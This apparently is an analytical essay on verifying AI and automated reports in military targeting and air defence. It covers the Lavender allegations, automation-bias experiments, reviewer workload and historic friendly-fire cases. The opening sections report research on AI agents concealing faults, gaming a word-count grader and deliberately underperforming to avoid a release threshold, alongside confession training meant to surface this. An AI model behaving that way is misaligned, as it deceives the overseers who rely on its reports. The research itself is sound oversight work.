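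Newer models can do much better if they have the records and clear instructions. Yang and colleagues built a checker, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It splits a report into claims and compares each with the log from before the report was written. On 419 real reports, it scored 93 per cent on macro-F1, a measure that falls when a checker misses false reports or flags honest ones. The same model scored about 80 per cent when the researchers gave it the log and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

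FaithDetector's developers also labelled the reports, so an outside test would be valuable. A buyer would need separate miss and false-alarm rates, because neither can be worked out from the combined score. Still, the result is evidence that language models can do at least some checking of agents. Advani's judges were older models, and only some of his tests told them to verify specific points.

### Training models to admit faults

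Asking an agent to be honest helps somewhat. When Rocchia added "Be honest in your response" to the prompt, the share of answers that left out the missing query fell from 73 to 9 per cent. Most of the remaining answers mentioned the missing query but still relied on the old data. When Guo and colleagues told three models not to guess and to report any anomaly, concealment fell from 64 to 25 per cent in the first model, from 83 to 50 per cent in the second and from 78 to 30 per cent in the third.

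OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output, called a confession, after its main answer. The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed them, and notes any uncertainties. During training, a separate model scores the confession only for honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the main answer's score. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for its answer and also be rewarded for admitting that it cheated.

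Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* why they expect confessions to work. An agent facing a hard programming task might have a 10 per cent chance of solving it and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader, so cheating is more likely to be rewarded. But once the agent has cheated, it can easily prove that it did, so an honest confession is more likely to earn its reward than another attempt to fool a grader.

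In one experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting words. The model learned to write false word counts after its sentences, and the grader became worse at judging the answers. The model's confessions became more accurate over the same period, and by the end it confessed nearly every time it had broken the rules, even though the same grader scored the confessions.

Across OpenAI's tests, which were designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke instructions and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases on average. That figure appears to be a share of all answers, including those with nothing to confess. If the model had misbehaved in 20 per cent of answers, it would have failed to confess 22 per cent of its misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and trained the model only on a small scale.

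Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. Training made the model more likely to admit when its misbehavior had caused it to fail an instruction. It made little difference when the model had behaved well, so it didn't lead to many more false confessions. Results appeared to get worse on one test, where models could deliberately answer badly to avoid a threshold that would stop their release. In most of the apparent failures, which were borderline, the model admitted giving wrong answers but not its reason for doing so. The researchers also gave a monitoring model either the confession or the tested model's written reasoning. The reasoning was more useful in many cases, though some of these tests weren't designed to detect wrongdoing.

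Keeping confessions separate from the main score may be important. *HACKTRACE* (2026) tested using a model's self-reports to penalise cheating during training. In one experiment, the average cheating score that self-reports gave honest, successful runs had risen to 0.37 by the end. The average from a detector trained on observed behaviour was 0.01. Cheating was rare under both methods, but the self-report penalty fell increasingly on honest work.

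Confessions help least with plain errors. OpenAI found that most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, where the instructions were ambiguous or the model hadn't noticed its mistake. An agent trained this way might admit it had skipped 400 sites, but it couldn't confess to overlooking a gunman it never recognised. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model may give honest answers only to the questions people know to ask. If nobody asks whether the camera could detect a buried mine, an honest confession may not include that information.

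## Giving operators the time and means to check

Tracing a report, comparing sensors and reading an agent's log all take staff time. If an army wants to strike 1,000 targets in 24 hours, roughly the pace of the first day of the Iran war, one review desk working without pause for those 24 hours can spend about 86 seconds on each target. Ten desks can spend about 14 minutes on each.

Suppose the screen already answers the six questions about a clear report, from what was observed to what would have triggered a warning. If a reviewer needs 20 seconds to read and judge each answer, the check takes two minutes, which is more than a single desk has. If the reviewer also has to find a recent image, compare it with an older one and telephone the engineers about a survey, one file might take half an hour. These times are assumptions, but a unit can measure its own and work out how many desks it needs:

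Desks needed = targets per day × minutes per target ÷ 1,440

Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day, at half an hour each, takes 21 desks staffed around the clock, or 63 reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break. An army can spread out the work on fixed targets by reviewing them weeks before a war, but someone then has to check shortly before the strike that nothing has changed.

Files also arrive in bursts. If 300 come in within an hour, ten desks that spend 14 minutes on each will take about seven hours to clear them, and a missile launcher can move or fire while its file waits. *Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence*, a US Army War College paper by Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, predicts such queues in a large war, because software could find thousands of possible targets faster than analysts can re-inspect them.

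### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known claim of rushed review concerns Lavender, software the Israeli army used in Gaza to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published an investigation based on unnamed intelligence sources. Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) relays the investigation's main allegation that officers could adopt Lavender's lists early in the war without examining the intelligence behind them. One source reported spending about "20 seconds" on each target, only to make sure the target was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp".

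According to Ynetnews, the sources also said that the army approved Lavender for wide use after a random sample showed it to be 90 per cent accurate. They said it marked 37,000 men. If "90 per cent accurate" means that nine in ten of those marked were militants, about 3,700 were not. Checking the target's sex would have removed few of these errors. Suppose the system marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 10 of those 100 are women. Removing the women leaves 90 errors among 990 people, so the error rate falls only from 10 to 9.1 per cent.

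The Guardian also reported the story, and the IDF, Israel's armed forces, told the paper that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the military may attack. It denied using AI to predict whether a person is a terrorist. It also said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) points out that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews. He thinks the two accounts are largely compatible, because the army describes how its process is supposed to work and the sources describe what staff did under pressure. But the accounts conflict on what Lavender is. A later Washington Post investigation, republished by the NZ Herald, cites three people who say that Lavender scores how likely each person is to belong to a militant group, and such a score is a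 prediction whatever the army calls the software.

The Post's investigation also reports that vetting a recommendation from Lavender or Gospel, a related system, took between three minutes and five hours, longer than the claimed 20 seconds. But it adds that the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction and reduced this to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that some troops attacked people without confirming the prediction, and another person said that at certain times the only confirmation required was that the target was male.

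Some researchers have since cited the Post's investigation as evidence that the early reports of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong. That is a fair point about the length of a typical review, since the 20-second figure comes from one source describing personal practice. But it doesn't answer the more serious charge that staff sometimes confirmed only the target's sex. Two investigations report this, although they may share sources. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, notes that outsiders can't fully judge the claims without access to the army's systems.

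The pace of the bombing also leaves it unclear whether targets were reviewed carefully. The Israeli air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour. Elliott estimates that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty for targeting at any time, and considers careful review at that pace implausible. By his own figures, though, each lawyer had almost 17 minutes per target. That might be enough for a rocket site the army had struck before, but far too little for a family home. A former military lawyer objected in a comment on Elliott's article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review, and that Elliott had relied too readily on unnamed sources.

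### Relying on a system too much or too little

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe two forms of automation bias. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no alert. They cite a Tesla driver who died in 2016 when the car's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film and ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A convoy that drives onto a mined bridge because the screen shows no threat makes the same kind of error.

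The opposite fault, algorithm aversion, is rejecting a system's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgment. Both faults have led to deaths, as the cases of the Patriot missile crews and the crew of the warship USS Vincennes show. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example where human intervention makes things worse. When an F/A-18 is catapulted off an aircraft carrier, its pilot is supposed to keep their hands off the control stick, because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

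A reviewer can also do harm by rejecting correct reports. In the 2,000-site example, suppose reviewers recheck all 1,815 clear reports, catch 5 of the 10 false ones and wrongly reject 5 per cent of the 1,805 correct ones. The risk at a site still counted as clear falls from 0.55 to 0.29 per cent, but search teams must visit another 90 harmless sites.

#### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook and colleagues tested over-reliance in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Volunteers briefly saw aerial images marked as enemies or civilians, then classified an image without its mark and decided whether to fire a missile. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer. When it disagreed, they usually reversed their decision, and their final answers were substantially less accurate than their first.

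Random advice can make a person less accurate. Suppose someone is right 70 per cent of the time alone, the robot disagrees at random half the time, and the person gives way in 60 per cent of disagreements. The person's final answers will be right only 58 per cent of the time. But the volunteers couldn't check the robot's advice, because they couldn't go back to the marked images. A reviewer who can open the original picture is better placed to check.

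#### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave people a task in which checking was possible. They compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all of whom were 25 or younger and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the taper of its wings and the shape of its wing tips and tail.

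After giving a first answer, most participants received a recommendation from a supposed AI or human analyst and could then change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer.

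Across all these rounds, including those with correct advice, members of the public switched to a wrong AI answer 9.0 per cent of the time and cadets 3.9 per cent. After adjusting for differences between the groups, the researchers estimate that the public followed wrong advice about 18 per cent of the time when they received it, and cadets about 8 per cent. Cadets switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the source as well tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public.

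The figures for rejecting correct advice, again as shares of all rounds, are 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. But the advice was right in only about half the rounds, so these figures would mean that participants rejected most of the correct advice they received. More likely, the count includes people who already had the right answer and so had no reason to switch. The number of rounds supports this, since it roughly matches the total for all easy rounds with AI advice, not just for those where the advice contradicted the participant. If so, the experiment doesn't show how often people reject correct advice that conflicts with their own view. The researchers acknowledge that the measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's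 first answer.

The lower rate of automation bias among cadets is encouraging, but training may not be the cause. The cadets took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The researchers adjusted for practice scores, sex and knowledge of AI, but other differences may remain. The experiment also tested only errors of commission, so it doesn't show whether cadets would notice a threat that the system had failed to mention, as an operator given a false all-clear would have to.

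There is even less evidence on serving personnel. Kahn and colleagues call their experiment the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and their participants were not yet officers. Earlier surveys of military groups found that some trust AI in theory but are conservative about how it should be used. Officers' survey answers may not predict how they act on a night shift with 200 files waiting.

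#### Rare errors

Improving the software can make its remaining errors harder for reviewers to catch. In the baggage experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed a larger share of the items they were looking for when those items were rare, and people who seldom found anything stopped searching sooner. If only one target file in a hundred is wrong, reviewers may miss a larger share of the wrong files than they did when the software was worse.

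### When explanations make checking cheaper

Developers often try to prevent over-reliance by having the system explain its answer. Fok and Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation improves decisions only if it helps the user verify the answer. For example, if a program marks the left exit of a maze as reachable and draws the route, the user can check in a few seconds whether the route crosses a wall. If the program instead lists the features of the maze that most influenced its answer, the user still has to solve the maze.

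"Clear, because the software detected no human shapes" is an explanation of the second kind. It shows the convoy commander how the software reached its answer but not whether the software missed someone. A link to the picture is more useful if it opens quickly. Opening pictures for 1,000 targets takes 83 minutes at five seconds each, but 50 hours if reviewers have to spend three minutes finding each one in another system.

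In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied how people use explanations and evidence together. They asked 208 online participants to judge eight factual claims with the help of an AI system that was right about half of them. Everyone saw the AI's verdict and its certainty and could open two evidence documents in the same window. One group also received an explanation of the verdict, a second an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, and a third neither. Participants had five minutes per claim to choose between using the AI's verdict and asking for more research.

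The type of explanation made no measurable difference to how often people relied on the AI. Overall, they used its verdict 73 per cent of the time when it was right and 36 per cent when it was wrong. They also asked for more research on about 27 per cent of the correct verdicts, which in an operations room would mean delays and unnecessary searches. Explanations did lead people to read less of the evidence. Participants opened all of it 83 per cent of the time in the group without explanations, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with them.

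These results fit Fok and Weld's argument, but they don't show that evidence reduces over-reliance, because every group had access to it. They do suggest that people check evidence more often when it is convenient. In earlier studies where the evidence was on outside pages, people clicked the links only 10 to 28 per cent of the time. Here, 64 per cent of participants opened both documents for every claim. The participants were civilians checking written claims, and they had more than three times as long per case as a single desk would have if it reviewed 1,000 targets a day.

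Warren and colleagues deliberately left out the sources of the evidence. Participants complained and tried to guess how reliable each document was, and some trusted documents more if they contained statistics. A military display should therefore show beside each picture which sensor took it and when, or reviewers may judge its reliability by how precise it looks.

A report that an area is clear is harder to check than an alarm, even when the reviewer has the picture open. The software can draw a box around a gunman it reports, so the reviewer has to look only inside the box, but when it reports nobody, the reviewer has to search the whole picture. Designers can make part of this check easier by shading every area that the sensor didn't cover or couldn't see into. The commander could then see at once that trees hide 15 metres of the road, without searching the rest of the picture for a gunman.

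### Designing the review step

A reviewer who judges the evidence before seeing the AI's answer can act as an independent check. But Holbrook's volunteers and the West Point cadets also answered before receiving advice, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one. The software should therefore record the first answer permanently and send disagreements to a second person. In the 2,000-site example, if the reviewer is as accurate as the system and makes mistakes independently of it, the second person would need to examine only the roughly 199 sites where they disagree.

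However, the first reviewer has to examine all 2,000 sites without help, which is the work the system was supposed to save. At two minutes a site, that takes about 67 hours. A short-staffed unit could use this method only for the decisions where an error would do the most harm and for a random sample of the rest.

Reviewers also need the original images, intercepts and records. The NZ Herald reported that an analyst in Israel could open the information behind a prediction with a double click, but that senior commanders were not told whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or from human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," a former official said. Those commanders could not have known which recommendations needed a closer look.

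Access to the raw data matters most for catching missed threats. A missed threat produces no alert, so Lowrance and colleagues conclude that analysts can catch such errors only by spot-checking sensor data without cues from the AI. In the 2,000-site example, a spot check of 100 sites reported clear would include no missed threat more than half the time. When it did include one, the analyst would still have to recognise it.

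#### Limiting the number of cases

A commander can protect review time by limiting how many files each reviewer handles in a shift. At 14 minutes a file, a reviewer can finish about 34 in eight hours without a break, so a limit of 25 or 30 would be realistic. The software should mark any file beyond the limit "not reviewed" instead of letting someone approve it in seconds. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* relays an Israeli intelligence officer's reported view that having a human review every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". If that was true, the army could have struck fewer targets, found more reviewers or openly accepted unreviewed strikes. Viveros Álvarez (2024) warns in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* that the speed and scale of AI targeting can reduce human control to pressing a button.

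Limits can also be dangerous, because an enemy launcher that stays in the queue may fire on the reviewer's own side. Lowrance and colleagues therefore propose varying the amount of review. Their software would let some detections skip the first human inspection and send the others to an analyst, depending on how confident the AI is and how much risk the commander accepts. A person would still have to authorise every strike.

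This makes sense if the confidence scores are reliable. The Air Force program that was "confidently wrong" would have passed an 85 per cent threshold, so its wrong detections would have skipped the first inspection. The officer who authorises strikes would then be the only person who could catch them, and would have more files to read because fewer would be held up waiting for an analyst. A safer version would suspend the shortcut whenever the sensor, terrain or type of target is new, and never apply it to buildings where civilians might live.

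#### Planting errors and recording decisions

Planting files with known faults makes it possible to measure how many bad files a reviewer catches. It also makes bad files more common, which may keep reviewers searching for longer. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target files are badly out of date. Adding 50 planted files raises the share of bad files from 2 to almost 7 per cent. At 14 minutes each, reviewing the planted files takes about 12 hours. The software has to remove them before anyone can order a strike, and it should tell the reviewer straight after each decision whether the file was planted.

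A reviewer who catches 40 of the 50 planted faulty files has a measured catch rate of 80 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 66 to 90 per cent. Like any seeded test, this one should also include harmless cases, in this case accurate files that look suspicious, such as one for a headquarters in a former school.

The software should record each reviewer's first and final answers, the reason for any rejection, and which images the reviewer opened and for how long. Rejections are especially valuable because they show developers where the system fails, but someone has to follow up a sample of them, since a rejected report may have been correct. Without such records, even basic questions may have no answer later. The US military can't say whether AI was involved in the 2024 strike in Iraq that, according to Airwars, killed a 20-year-old student.

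### Recognising a rubber stamp

A reviewer who approves nearly everything may be approving files without checking them, or may be checking files that are nearly all sound. The table shows four imaginary reviewers who each receive the same 1,000 files, 20 of which are bad.

| Reviewer | Sound files approved (of 980) | Bad files approved (of 20) | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 980 | 0 | 98.0% |
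| Approves everything | 980 | 20 | 100% |
| Rejects 2% at random | 960 | 20 | 98.0% |
| Catches 80% of bad files, wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones | 931 | 4 | 93.5% |

A reviewer who makes no mistakes and one who rejects files at random can have the same approval rate, so a commander who demanded more rejections as proof of diligence could get them without any more careful review. The approval rate is informative only when someone knows roughly how many files are bad. If a tenth of Lavender's marks were wrong, for example, a careful reviewer should have rejected about a tenth of them, and an approval rate of 99 per cent would have been strong evidence that files were being approved without a real check.

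The length of a review doesn't show on its own how thorough it was. Twenty seconds may be enough to confirm a tank in open desert that the same analyst examined an hour ago. A reviewer can also spend five hours on a file and still rely on an old image. Spending the same 20 seconds on an apartment block as on the tank, or approving files without opening the pictures, is more suspicious. The range of three minutes to five hours in the Post's investigation doesn't show how long a review typically took. To find that out, an investigator would need the time spent on each file and a record of what the analyst opened.

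Planted errors give the clearest evidence of whether reviewers are really checking, because a reviewer who isn't will approve bad files as often as sound ones. If a reviewer approves ten planted bad files in a row, the commander can be fairly sure that something is wrong, since someone who catches half of such files would approve all ten only about once in a thousand times. The cause may still be the workload. If everyone catches a smaller share of bad files when the queue grows, the commander should add reviewers or accept fewer targets before blaming the reviewers.

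## Deciding when the display and other evidence disagree

A crew that checks a report sometimes finds that the display and other evidence disagree. In air defence, the contact (an object detected by radar) may be only minutes away, so the crew has to decide whether to fire while still unsure what it is.

Decision theory offers a rule for this choice. Let p be the probability that the contact is hostile, C1 the cost of a wrongful engagement (an attack on something harmless) and C2 the cost of wrongly holding fire. The expected cost of firing is (1 − p) × C1, and the expected cost of holding fire is p × C2. Firing is therefore the better choice only if

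p > C1 ÷ (C1 + C2)

If a commander judges a wrongful engagement four times as bad as wrongly holding fire, the threshold for firing is 4 ÷ 5, or 80 per cent. A captain with several hundred people aboard might judge wrongly holding fire four times as bad, which makes the threshold 20 per cent. Passing either threshold doesn't make an attack lawful. Officers who agree on the evidence can still disagree about firing if they use different ratios, so commanders should settle the ratio before a contact appears.

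In the 2,000-site example, 90 of the 185 flagged sites hold a threat, so a flag alone indicates a 49 per cent probability of a threat. That is enough to justify sending a search team, but not an attack if the threshold for attacking is 80 per cent.

### When another reading is worth the wait

Suppose each threat left alone counts as 1 point of harm and each attack on a harmless site counts as 4. Attacking all 185 flagged sites results in 380 points of harm, and attacking none results in 90. If the commander waits for a second, independent sensor with the same error rates and attacks only where it agrees, the attacks hit 81 threats and just under 5 harmless sites, leaving 9 threats. The total is about 28 points, so waiting is far better than either immediate choice, provided the threats can't strike in the meantime.

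A third reading is worth less. When both sensors have flagged a site, the probability of a threat is 94 per cent, and attacking all these sites immediately loses about 19 points. Requiring a third sensor to agree would spare nearly all the harmless sites but miss another 8 threats, for a total loss of about 9 points, 10 fewer than attacking immediately. Waiting for the third reading is a mistake if more than 10 of the other 73 threats, about one in seven, would strike before it arrived.

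A crew needs to know the last moment it can fire and when the next reading will come. A reading that comes after that moment can't help the crew decide, and neither can a second look at the same faulty reading.

### Identification friend or foe

Armed forces try to recognise their own aircraft using identification friend or foe (IFF). A ship or missile battery sends a radio query, and a transponder on the aircraft replies with a code. Only friendly forces can answer queries in the encrypted modes, but any aircraft can use Mode III, which civil aircraft use.

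A valid encrypted reply is strong evidence that an aircraft is friendly, but the lack of a reply is ambiguous. The aircraft may be an enemy, an airliner without military codes, or a friend with a broken transponder, or the ship's own equipment may have failed.

Suppose 1,000 military aircraft approach a ship, 100 of them hostile, and 95 per cent of the friendly ones reply. The 100 hostile aircraft and 45 friendly ones are then silent, so a silent aircraft has a 69 per cent probability of being hostile. If the ship's own equipment has failed, all 1,000 appear silent and the probability is only 10 per cent. A captain whose threshold for firing is 20 per cent should fire in the first case and hold fire in the second, but both cases may look the same on the display.

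IFF played a part in three well-documented mistakes.

| | USS Vincennes, 1988 | Patriot battery, 2003 | USS Gettysburg, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the system showed | A climbing aircraft using Mode III, which the crew had labelled "F-14" | A missile heading for the battery | Returning jets marked "unknown" |
| Other evidence | A nearby ship's captain judged the aircraft no threat | Little, because the battery had no direct link to headquarters | Other watch staff in the strike group had enough information to prevent the mistake |
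| Time to decide | About 3 minutes 40 seconds | About 1 minute | Enough, according to the Navy |
| What the crew did | Shot down an airliner, killing 290 people | Shot down a British aircraft, killing two | Fired at two US jets and hit one, whose crew ejected |

### USS Vincennes and the climbing airliner

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that Iranian fighters also used. Accounts differ on whether Aegis, the ship's combat system, identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reports that it did not, because Aegis can't identify types of aircraft. The Aegis tapes recorded a steady climb to 13,500 feet and a single Mode III code. The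 crew decided that the contact was an F-14, and one of them added that label to it on the large screen, where it looked like the system's own finding.

The mistake probably began with a real signal from another aircraft. The sailor responsible for identification selected the airliner on a separate IFF control box as it took off and kept it selected for almost 90 seconds. The airliner's symbol moved towards the ship, but the box kept receiving replies from the area around the airfield. The box then displayed a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s, though Aegis never attached the code to the airliner's track. A military aircraft on the ground could have sent the code, since atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far.

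Captain Will Rogers had announced that he would fire at 20 miles, but he held off, partly because the ship had detected no fighter radar. In the last half-minute before his decision, a sailor began to report, wrongly, that the aircraft was descending. The large screen couldn't show altitude, which appeared only on small readouts at individual consoles. The air-warfare officer beside Rogers had one of these readouts in front of him, but he passed on the report without checking the readout. Rogers fired at about ten miles.

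One officer on Vincennes had stood up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and Rogers had raised a hand to acknowledge it. The captain of USS Sides, a frigate about 18 miles away, had judged the aircraft no threat because of its course, its lack of radar emissions and the F-14's limited ability to attack ships. The published timeline, which the Pentagon partly redacted, doesn't show him telling the crew of Vincennes.

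Senior officers who reviewed the inquiry disagreed about how much the false report of a descent mattered. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought it "may have been pivotal". Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, because an aircraft at that height could still attack and little time remained. Crist's view is more persuasive. The other warning signs were that the aircraft took off 27 minutes late, flew three or four miles from the centre of a 20-mile-wide corridor and didn't answer the ship's warnings. These signs also fitted a delayed airliner whose pilot wasn't listening to the distress frequency. It would have been much harder to explain why an airliner would dive towards the ship.

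The false account persisted after the decision to fire. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reports that Crowe at first said publicly that the plane had been diving and was outside its usual corridor. One altitude the crew remembered, 7,800 feet, was actually the airliner's altitude 33 seconds after the missile hit it.

Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the inquiry, thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data. He also judged that Rogers had acted prudently on what his crew told him, and recommended no disciplinary action. The case supports checking a spoken report against the measurement behind it before firing. Reading an altitude takes a second or two, but it takes two readings to tell whether the aircraft is climbing. Fogarty recommended an option to show altitude on the large screen, and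 a mode that would keep the IFF box on the selected aircraft.

### The Patriot battery and the Tornado

The Patriot crew made the opposite mistake by accepting what the system showed. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, local time, an American battery in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Its display showed the symbol for a radar-homing (anti-radiation) missile coming straight towards the battery. The object was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending to its base.

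The British inquiry, summarised in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that the computer classified missiles by their flight profile and other features, including the lack of an IFF reply. The computer's criteria were very broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and the Tornado's descent met them. Criteria based on the missiles Iraq was known to have would have been narrower.

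The Tornado's encrypted IFF had passed a check on the ground, but nobody found firm evidence that it answered any query during the mission. The most likely cause was a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The navigator had checked the switches, but they showed only the command, not whether the IFF was working, like the light at Three Mile Island. The missile battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used.

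Coco (2023), in *Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility*, notes that the incident is often cited as an example of automation bias, and contrasts the crew with Petrov, who disbelieved the Soviet alarm of 1983. The crew could have overridden the classification, though it had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. But it had little other evidence to check the display against. Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a wider picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

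Waiting would probably have saved the Tornado, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. According to the inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from classification to destruction, which may be a different interval. But if the missile had been real, waiting could have let it destroy the battery's radar and kill the crew. A battery can sometimes switch off its radar instead, which leaves an anti-radiation missile without a target but also leaves the battery unable to detect other missiles.

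American investigators found that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within its rules, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If so, following the rules more closely would not have prevented the accident. The rules let a crew fire on the basis of a classification alone. The case is a reason for crews to ask what a classification is based on and, if there is time, to wait for the next reading.

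Patriot's record doesn't support switching such systems off. Within two weeks, Patriot batteries also locked on to an American F-16 and hit a US Navy jet. Even so, SpaceNews reports that the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, called Patriot's performance against missiles a "substantial success".

### USS Gettysburg and its own side's jets

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was defending the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea against missiles and drones launched by the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. American jets were returning to the carrier. Gettysburg's crew mistook them for anti-ship missiles, shot one down, narrowly missed a second, and targeted a third but didn't fire.

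IFF and Link 16, two systems for recognising friendly aircraft, had been unreliable for weeks. Link 16, a data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the Navy's investigation as blaming "expectation and false belief" that both were working. Observers on Gettysburg also believed that all the friendly aircraft had already landed. This belief explained why they saw no friendly aircraft on the display, and it gave them reason to think that any aircraft that appeared was hostile.

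Crew members had noticed IFF faults, but The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that nobody properly passed this information up the chain of command. The staff on duty didn't know the system was failing. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, a blog commentary, claims that Gettysburg's missile system queries every target before launch and will not fire at one that returns a valid encrypted (Mode 5) reply. If that is right, the fault also disabled the last automatic safeguard, because the system would not receive the reply needed to block a launch.

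Despite the faults, the Navy's investigation called the captain's decision to fire "neither responsible nor prudent" given all the information available to him. Task & Purpose quotes its finding that watch staff across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. They failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague is making a mistake. The U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) also blames a lack of training together. Gettysburg had operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the incident.

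The shooting should also have stopped sooner. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", and the strike group's lawyer noticed friendly tracks on what Gettysburg had identified as a missile, but the group's watch captain did not order a cease-fire for almost five minutes. Gettysburg fired its two missiles within about a minute of each other, so even a prompt order might have come too late for the second jet, but it could have protected any others.

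This case supports checking whether the identification equipment works before treating silence as a sign of hostility. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* raises the same issue about a later incident, asking whether a crew, its software or both failed to recognise the aircraft's IFF. The remedy depends on the answer, because repairing transponders won't help if the people or software receiving a good reply don't recognise it.

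### Where the lessons conflict

Neither "trust the system" nor "trust the human" works as a rule in all of these cases. Trusting the altitude and code that Aegis recorded might have saved Flight 655, whereas several people on Vincennes were sure that the plane was a diving fighter. The Patriot crew trusted the system, and two airmen died. Neither rule would have helped on Gettysburg, because the display didn't identify the jets as friendly and the crew wrongly believed that the equipment behind it was working.

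Separating measurements from inferences works better. Altitude was measured, while people inferred "F-14" and a computer inferred "anti-radiation missile". When a measurement contradicts an inference, operators should usually trust the measurement, whether a person or a computer made the inference. That would have helped Rogers. It would have helped the Patriot crew less, because the Tornado's real speed, height and heading did fit a missile. A missing IFF reply is a measurement only if the equipment works, and on Gettysburg it wasn't working properly.

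The cases also differ on whether waiting helps. A longer wait would probably have saved the Tornado, but Rogers waited and received false reports. Waiting can also be fatal. In May 1987, USS Stark had not fired when an Iraqi aircraft hit it with missiles in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. Fogarty listed that attack among the reasons for Rogers's decision. Extra time is useful only if someone is assigned to get a particular reading during it.

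Crowe rightly wrote that nobody can double-check every piece of data in the heat of battle, so a captain has to rely on subordinates to some extent. But he also wanted a senior air-warfare officer to confirm or reject important reports, especially those that change the tactical picture just before firing. The officer needs to check only the two or three facts that could reverse the decision. For Vincennes, these were whether the aircraft was climbing and whether the military code belonged to it.

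### Defaults, vetoes and broken equipment

A crew with a minute to decide has no time to debate what to do if the evidence remains mixed, so its commanders should set a default in advance for each kind of contact and area. Well before the last safe moment to fire, the default can be to keep tracking, send warnings and ask a named second source. At the last moment, the crew should decide using the agreed weighting of the harm from firing wrongly against the harm from failing to fire. A battery that has already suffered several missile attacks may need a lower threshold for firing than one beside a busy air corridor, and its commander should say so openly.

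Defaults also have drawbacks. After the loss of Flight 655, Fogarty proposed telling Iran that US forces would presume an aircraft harmless only if it crossed the Gulf above 25,000 feet. This would have given crews a simple test, but every large aircraft below that height would have been suspect, including an airliner still climbing from Bandar Abbas. He therefore also wanted airliners to reach that height over land before crossing the water. Crist rejected the notice to Iran because the relevant matters were already going through the International Civil Aviation Organization.

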